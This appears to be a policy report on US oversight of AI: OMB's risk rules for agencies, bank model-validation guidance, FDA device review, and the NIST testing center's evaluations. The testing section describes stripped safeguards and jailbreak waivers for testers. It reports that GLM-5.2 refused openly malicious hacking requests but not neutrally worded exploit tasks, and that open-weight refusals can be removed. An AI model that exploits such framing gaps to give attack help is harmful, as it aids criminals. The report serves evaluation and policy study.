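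For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline. Veterans Affairs said it had, and it had filled in the risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, so the requirements no longer applied to them. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped every use that fell short. Its inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

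NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that neither the independent review nor the monitoring plans were complete. The State Department had no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency was still checking its tools, and its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updates nor replied.

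Homeland Security had some excuse, since it had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. But the deadline had been set a year earlier, and the Biden administration had required similar practices in March 2024. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that it was "pretty concerning" if agencies were still struggling to report their progress.

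A Brookings report published on 15 April found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. OMB had required agencies to document the practices, so a missing entry was itself a failure. It does not prove that an agency skipped the safeguards, because an office might have tested a tool and left the field blank. Some agencies have since updated their entries.

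Homeland Security posted its update in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had now filled in most of the risk fields. It also disclosed that an ICE translation tool, which officers use in immigration interviews, had been in operation since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. The public record does not show whether the department's deployed tools met the requirements between April and July, or whether OMB ordered it to switch any of them off.

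### Reclassification as a way out

An agency can also meet the deadline by deciding that the rules do not apply. The Energy Department did this in April with both of its deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It did not reply to FedScoop's request for comment. The change may well have been correct, since these are general office assistants and staff may use them only for routine tasks such as drafting emails. The Environmental Protection Agency likewise reclassified a records management system.

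Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 85% were still classed as high-impact in 2025. Agencies had downgraded 32 uses, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement, and upgraded eight. These figures exclude later changes and any use that Brookings could not match by name.

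In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. The broader test in the 2024 rules was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. One of the downgraded uses helps FBI field offices triage threats. An agent presumably decides which threats to pursue, so an agency can argue that the AI is not a principal basis for that decision. But if the tool puts a real threat at the bottom of a long list, the agent may never read it, and the tool will have greatly influenced the outcome.

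Agencies placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told the site that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all. That rule would be clearer but would also cover many trivial uses, such as correcting the grammar in a caseworker's notes. The 2024 wording was a reasonable compromise between the two.

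OPM's August memorandum encourages agencies to use the narrower test. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies were too often treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool could assess candidates and recommend whom to hire without the minimum safeguards. OPM's conditions partly address his objection, because they exclude cases where an official merely approves the AI's conclusion. But it is hard to find out whether officials really read the applications. OPM plans to cover AI in its oversight of agencies' hiring, which would provide a check from outside the agency, but it has not said how often it will review them.

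In Homeland Security's July inventory, Customs and Border Protection reclassified its mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and removed the risk information it had previously published. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification for each such decision. In the same inventory, ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses license plates back to the pilot stage, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. That change also removed the tool's risk fields, all of which had read "in-progress".

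This weakness was already evident in 2024, when GAO's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* found that Homeland Security did not verify whether it had described each use in its inventory correctly. A wrong description matters more now because the classification decides whether the safeguards apply. Having inspectors general or GAO check a sample of downgrades each year would cost far less than an outside review of every tool.

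### Buying AI, privacy and changes since 2025

Agencies buy much of their AI, so their contracts affect how well they can test it. OMB issued M-25-22, a companion memorandum on procurement, on the same day as M-25-21. M-25-22 requires agencies to have policies to ensure that the AI they acquire complies with privacy law. M-25-21 encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they have bought and to check that vendors have not trained their models on the test data, which would inflate the scores.

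In December 2025, OMB added M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), to carry out the president's order on ideological neutrality in AI. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies so that contracts for large language models require compliance with the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles". Staff must also have a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Vendors must supply acceptable-use policies and documentation about their systems and data, but OMB cautioned agencies against demanding sensitive details such as model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (2026). The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

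GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026) examines how well OMB's guidance deals with privacy. GAO convened 12 experts, who identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy when using AI. GAO then selected the ten that OMB could reasonably address. OMB's guidance fully addressed two of them (building the skills of federal staff and expanding the use of AI systems that have privacy protections) and partly addressed the other eight. For example, OMB did not clearly explain how agencies should evaluate and audit models that contain sensitive information, or how to keep such information separate from other training data.

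An agency's impact assessment must document the effects of its AI on privacy, but the assessment is weaker because OMB does not list the known privacy risks to look for. M-25-21 warns that a model can reveal details of the data used to develop it, but an internal reviewer with no background in privacy might miss the other risks. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known risks, and that it either issue further guidance or help agencies share what they have learned.

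OMB had not replaced M-25-21 by 24 June 2026, the date of the newest entry on its list of memoranda. On 27 August, OPM still treated M-25-21 as controlling and said it would prevail over OPM's hiring advice if the two conflicted. However, OPM had developed that advice in consultation with OMB. Agencies that follow the advice can exempt more of their hiring tools than cautious agencies had been exempting, even though the memorandum's wording has not changed.

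## Older federal rules for independent review of bank models and medical devices

Federal supervisors were reviewing private companies' algorithms long before OMB wrote its rules for agencies. Bank supervisors published guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the sale of more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI. The bank supervisors and the FDA rely on general laws about sound banks and safe devices, so they didn't need an AI law to begin this work.

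### The 2011 guidance on bank models

Three agencies supervise most US banks for financial soundness: the Federal Reserve, the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that oversees national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

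The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A formula that estimates the chance that a borrower will default is a model, and so is a machine-learning system that does the same. A model can cause losses if it contains errors, or if it is sound but a bank uses it for something it was not designed to do.

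The main safeguard is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They need good incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the volume of new loans has poor incentives, and one who cannot follow the mathematics will miss errors. Even a competent validator may achieve nothing if the head of lending can ignore her.

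Validators should generally have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. They should also have explicit authority to challenge developers and report to someone senior enough to get problems fixed. This is stricter than OMB's standard for federal agencies, which only requires that the reviewer did not take part in development. But the validators are usually still bank employees. They have excellent access to models built in-house, but their findings are normally shared only between the bank and its supervisors.

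The agencies said banks should validate each model before first using it. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. The agencies also told banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. The yearly review could be short, since it might only confirm that earlier work still held. The agencies considered it good practice to repeat the full validation "at some fixed interval", which the bank chose.

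SR 11-7 was guidance, not a regulation, but bank examiners gave it force. They can inspect a bank's records, question its staff and require it to correct weaknesses. A poor examination rating can delay a merger, and the banking agencies can issue formal orders and fines for unsafe practices or violations of law.

### A credit-scoring model in validation

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model that predicts whether a personal loan will default within a year. A separate validation team first examines the design, checking whether the training data resemble the bank's customers and whether the developers considered alternatives. The team also changes the inputs slightly. If an extra $100 of annual income moves an applicant's predicted risk from 4% to 9%, the model is probably unstable.

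The team then back-tests the model, comparing its forecasts with what happened to 10,000 loans from a period the developers did not use. The last column gives the range in which actual defaults should fall about 95% of the time if the forecasts are right.

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 38 | 28–52 |
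| B | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 96 | 72–108 |
| C | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 131 | 99–141 |
| D | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 165 | 100–140 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.7% | 370 | 430 | 334–406 |

For a band with *n* loans and a predicted default rate *p*, the range is roughly *np* ± 1.96√(*np*(1 − *p*)). In band D that is 120 ± 20. The calculation assumes that loans default independently. In a recession many borrowers lose their jobs at once, so the true range is wider. A careful validator would therefore not reject a model for a result just outside the calculated range, but 165 is far outside it.

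The model still ranks borrowers correctly, because the actual default rate rises from each band to the next, but it underestimates the risk in band D. If the bank loses $6,000 on each default, the 45 extra defaults cost it $270,000 that it did not price into the loans.

The validators look for the cause and find that 400 of the band D loans came through a new partnership with an online shop. The model predicted 48 defaults among these customers, and 90 occurred. Among the other 600 it predicted 72, and 75 occurred. The model works for the customers it was built for, but the bank has also used it for people it does not describe well. The validators bar its use for the shop's customers until the developers have retrained it. The bank then runs the old and new versions side by side to check that the new one does better.

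After launch, the bank also tracks overrides, where loan officers depart from the model's recommendation. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants the model would have rejected, and only nine default instead of the 30 the model predicted. The officers evidently know something the model does not capture. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated consistently successful overrides as a sign that a model needs revision.

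These checks mostly protect the bank. If the model wrongly rejects a reliable borrower, the bank loses a little interest income, and the mistake doesn't show up in its default figures. Laws against discrimination in lending protect some of those applicants, but a model can pass this kind of back-test and still be unfair to them.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method. The new definition still covers the credit-scoring model above, but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

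The current guidance keeps effective challenge but drops the yearly minimum. How often a bank validates a model now depends on the model's purpose, how much it changes, and practical constraints. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, provided it considers suitable controls. In 2011 the agencies allowed similar early use when a bank had too little data to validate a model first.

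The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulations from 2021 already stopped examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance, so this changed the law less than it might seem. Supervisors can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor model risk management. An examiner who finds that the credit-scoring model has gone three years without validation would therefore have to show that this endangers the bank, which is hard to do before losses occur.

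The same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the handbook its examiners used for models.

The case for loosening the rules is that validation costs money and delays useful tools. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate their models every year. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that SR 11-7 was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models at all. For example, a bank that spends six months validating a better fraud detector suffers fraud in that time that the detector might have caught.

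Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has attacked the wider trend towards looser supervision. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. The critics have a good argument about the yearly review, at least. The old review could simply confirm earlier work, so dropping it for a bank's most important models probably saves little.

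### Generative and agentic AI in banks

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as making payments), both of which the agencies called "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore applies to a machine-learning credit score but not to a chatbot that reads an applicant's bank statements and drafts a lending decision. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of these tools. The agencies also planned to ask banks how they use AI.

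General-purpose models are hard to validate by the old methods. A bank can check a default forecast against whether the borrower later defaults, but there may be no later event against which to check a chatbot's answer to a customer. The answer may also differ each time, and the vendor may change the underlying model without showing the bank its code or data. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) describes an OCC report that listed unexplainable outputs and unsettled validation methods among the challenges of advanced AI. These challenges could become more serious, since the OCC also noted in the report that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions".

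American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. One reply is that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework. Another, from Harker (2026) in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is that examiners can use some of their existing tools to check that these systems operate safely. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies.

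On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its central idea is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. In the OCC's example, a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A person might approve each action beforehand for some uses, and for others watch the system and step in when necessary.

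The framework covers testing and independent challenge, but the OCC mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do. How often banks test and how independent the testers are can vary with the use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards but shows banks what examiners may consider. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly.

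### How the FDA reviews a device before sale

The FDA has a stronger power than bank examiners, because a company generally cannot sell an AI device that poses more than a low risk until the agency authorises it. Software usually counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA has relaxed its oversight of some tools that advise doctors and let them independently review the analysis behind a recommendation.

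Most AI devices go through a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker of a moderate-risk device must show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A device with no predicate can use the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

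Suppose a company makes software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. It picks a similar product as the predicate and tests its own software on 500 scans that experts have read, 200 of which show bleeding. The software flags 184 of the 200 scans with bleeding and wrongly flags 24 of the other 300. The company sends the FDA these results with a description of the software, its intended use and its training data. FDA reviewers can ask for more evidence, including clinical data, and can refuse clearance.

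The reviewers do not work for the company, but they generally rely on its tests rather than running their own. A company could make its software look better than it is by choosing unusually clear scans, so the reviewers need to look closely at where the scans came from.

For some lower-risk and moderate-risk devices, the company can first send its application to an outside organisation that the FDA has accredited. The company chooses and pays this reviewer, which must be independent of device makers and guard against conflicts of interest. Its accreditation lasts at most three years. The reviewer assesses the application against the FDA's criteria and recommends a decision. This can save time, but only the FDA can clear the device, normally within 30 days of the recommendation. Some products for managing and processing medical images are eligible, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives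 July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*.

A 510(k) clearance has no expiry date, and the FDA does not re-examine each device every year. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the agency can inspect makers and act against unsafe products. These reports are poorly suited to detecting a gradual decline in performance. If a hospital buys new scanners and the software starts missing a few more bleeds each month, perhaps nobody will connect the missed cases with the software.

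### Updating a device without a new application

A device maker normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI because retraining on more data is an ordinary way to improve a model. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan with its original application and, once the FDA has authorised it, can make the listed changes without applying again.

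The FDA's guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The brain-scan company might propose to retrain its software twice a year on scans from new machines. It would promise to test each version on 500 fresh scans and release a version only if it found at least 92% of bleeds and raised false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans.

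Suppose the first retrained version finds 188 of 200 bleeds, or 94%, but raises false alarms on 36 of 300 healthy scans, or 12%. The company cannot release it under the plan, even though it catches more bleeds, because it exceeds the limit on false alarms. The company also could not use the plan to make the software look for skull fractures, because that would be a new intended use and would need a new application.

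Under the plan, the FDA sets the passing standard in advance and the maker tests its own updates against it. The agency can inspect the records later, and a maker that ignores its plan may be selling the device illegally. But no outsider has to check the results before each update reaches hospitals. This is reasonable for small, measurable changes, since waiting months for clearance could leave patients with a worse version. The arrangement depends heavily on the test data, because a maker that reuses the same scans can gradually tune its software to them.

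### The evidence behind cleared devices

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). There is little evidence that these devices help patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Lunde searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study onward. Twelve had posted results, and three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

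An earlier review of 691 devices had similar results. IntuitionLabs reports that data from a randomised trial were cited for 1.6% of the devices, and patients' health outcomes were reported for fewer than 1%. Companies eventually recalled 5.8%, mostly because of software problems.

Lunde's search would miss unregistered trials and studies that do not name the product, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher. Some devices do not need such trials. A trial of software that makes scans less grainy might need tens of thousands of patients to show any effect on deaths, and comparing image quality would be more informative. The brain-scan software is different because an earlier warning helps only if a doctor sees it and treats the patient sooner, which a test on stored scans cannot show.

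The FDA defended its standards in a statement reproduced in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, saying that the listed devices had met its premarket requirements, including a focused review of their overall safety and effectiveness. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, points out that authorisation is different from clinical validation. A 510(k) compares a new device with an older one, so if nobody showed that the older device improved patients' health, equivalence to it doesn't show that the new one does.

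Lunde blames the reliance on predicates, poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials in many hospitals. Requiring a large trial of every device would be expensive, and a two-year trial might end after the maker had replaced the software. For tools that change who gets treatment first, the FDA could instead allow sales on the current evidence and require makers to collect outcome data from hospitals afterwards. It can already order studies of some devices after they go on sale.

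### Generative AI in medical devices

The Congressional Research Service found no sign in its 2026 report that the FDA had authorised a generative AI device. In March the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient app from RecovryAI. This status offers a maker closer contact with the FDA and faster review, but it does not permit sales.

The first difficulty is intended use. The FDA can test a claim that software finds bleeds in brain scans, but patients may ask a chatbot about any symptom in any wording, and no set of 500 test cases covers all of those questions. The app's maker may also rent its model from another company that updates it on its own schedule, and a change control plan could not easily accommodate those updates. A general-purpose chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims is usually not a device, even if millions of people ask it about their health.

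In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency acknowledged that these devices might bring risks that older software does not. The next month, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reported that the government was already letting some medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety to come later. For those products, the FDA would be giving up its strongest power, keeping a device off the market until the maker produces the evidence.

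## The Commerce Department's AI testing center

The Commerce Department's AI testing center is a small office inside NIST. It tests frontier models that American developers choose to share and Chinese models that anyone can download. It cannot keep a product off the market, as the FDA can, or demand records, as a bank examiner can, and developers do not have to change anything if the results are bad.

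### Three names in three years

The office began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, Lutnick said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". A week earlier, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it".

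The center stayed inside NIST. In its slides on the change, NIST (2025) called the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. According to SSTI's summary of the Commerce Department's announcement, the center was to write guidelines on AI security, sign voluntary agreements with developers, run evaluations with defence and intelligence agencies, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

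Testing continued much as before, but the center's stated aims were now mainly security and competition. In March 2026, NIST listed five areas of focus: spreading AI through the US economy, making other countries receptive to American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment could cover a dangerous American model, and the center tests for chemical and biological risks. But the office that looks for faults in American AI companies' products now also promotes those companies abroad.

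The office took its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the September 2026 order on "Super Intelligence". NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the main sentence of the center's 2025 mission, with "SI" in place of "AI". The more important changes in 2026 are to who runs the center and what it publishes.

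### What the testing agreements allow

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and the center has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

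The center can test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal. Testers use this version to measure what the model can do and the public version to measure how well the safeguards work. Developers also waive the terms of service that would normally forbid testers from "jailbreaking" a model, or bypassing its safeguards.

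Specialists from other agencies can take part in testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center chairs. Its members include the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so a weapons expert can ask a model questions whose answers are secret.

The center shares its results with the developer in confidence, to help improve the safeguards. NIST's public descriptions mention no duty to publish the findings, give no interval for repeat tests, and name no event, such as a major update, that would require one. The center can check a model again after release, but outsiders cannot tell whether a check is overdue. Even the existence of the agreements became harder to verify in May, when the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website describing those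 with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The center also has agreements with outside organisations that do not necessarily build frontier models, including the evaluator METR, the research institute RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. These agreements give it access to private tests and data. More than 290 organisations belong to the NIST AI Consortium, which develops ways of measuring AI systems. NIST has reorganised the consortium around "AI innovation and adoption" and describes six task groups on measurement and evaluation. The consortium can improve testing methods, but it does not decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

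### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

The center's best-documented recent evaluations are of open-weight Chinese models. Anybody can download and run these models, so the center needs no agreement with their developers to test them. The AI Action Plan also calls for the center to study Chinese models and publish the results "as appropriate".

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber operations, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It ran the model on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. The table shows selected results as the percentage of tasks solved, with the overall score in the last row.

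| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall score comes from a method that examiners developed for comparing students. Each model *i* has an ability *θ* and each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is

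*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

The center estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

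CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the best American ones, and about level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. The results differ mainly because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. DeepSeek's model did well on public mathematics and science questions but badly on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and so raise its score without making it more useful.

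Outsiders cannot check whether secret questions are fair, and the center's political leaders have an interest in hearing that China is behind. The center partly addressed this problem by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs, which was an awkward finding for American companies.

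The eight-month figure is an average that weights the five fields equally, so it can mislead somebody interested in only one of them. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but was far behind on cyber tasks. The cyber score was an estimate from a sample of the tasks.

### Testing Kimi K3 with the UK

In July 2026 the center and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot released the model.

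In the first test, Kimi K3 had to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. None of its attacks let the attacker run any code they liked on the victim's machine, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

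The second test simulated a break-in to a company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

That single success deserves more attention than the average, because an attacker can keep trying. If the true success rate were 10%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one success is compatible with anything from below 1% to about 45%. The simulation was also easier than a real target because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its designers had built in.

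The testers compared Kimi K3 with American models whose outer safeguards they had switched off to measure the models' full ability. Customers get the American models with those safeguards switched on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. So although the American models were more capable in these tests, an ordinary criminal might have got more help from the Chinese model.

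The center had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no criminal purpose. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so good results on such tests give limited assurance that the model won't be misused.

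### Who decides what the center publishes

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That order assigned other agencies to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still came out in July, so either officials made exceptions for them or the pause was narrower than the first accounts suggested.

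The center's July report on GLM-5.2 covers abilities, security and safeguards but not censorship, although the Action Plan specifically asked for research on it. CAISI had measured censorship in its 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, and found the model "highly censored in Chinese". *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, reported that the center had stopped publishing its research altogether.

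The center still publishes advice about testing, so that description is slightly too broad. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it. The center has also issued practices for handling incidents while developers train and test models. Developers and private evaluators can use this advice, but a hospital or power company choosing between models would get more from the test results.

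Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and results from classified tests may have to stay classified. But the Kimi K3 report shows that the center can publish success rates and limitations without revealing a working attack. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, sought a similar balance in June. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because its findings help companies avoid unsafe Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

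On 19 August the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy, removing a ban on political interference that had protected its scientists. According to a Senate Banking Committee (2026) letter, the new text also drops commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, and leaves out independent review of scientific methods. The dispute began over a Census Bureau report on voting by noncitizens. In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic senator Wyden (2026) named NIST among the department's bodies whose data the public relies on. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered an AI evaluation, but a scientist under pressure to do so can no longer cite the ban.

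### Leadership, money and the White House

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company. It was reasonable to be concerned about a recent employee of one developer testing its products and its rivals', but the administration should have dealt with that before appointing him, for example by arranging to keep him out of decisions about Anthropic.

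His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while keeping that job. The center still had no permanent leader in November.

According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the news site The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes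 decisions about AI.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal transfer. The staff still officially work for NIST, so if a member of Congress asked who delayed a report, NIST and the White House office might give different answers.

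Congress gives the center $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funds at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It says the UK institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The UK institute also has more than three times the staff.

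Developers do not fund the center, but they share models with it voluntarily, so a company that disliked an evaluation could decline to send its next model. Not all developers want a weak tester, however, and by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### What Congress asked

Members of Congress began pressing for answers in August, when five Democratic senators asked about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging whether a frontier model threatens national security (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They sent their letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) to six officials: three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff, Kratsios and Cairncross. The number of recipients suggests that it was hard to tell who was in charge.

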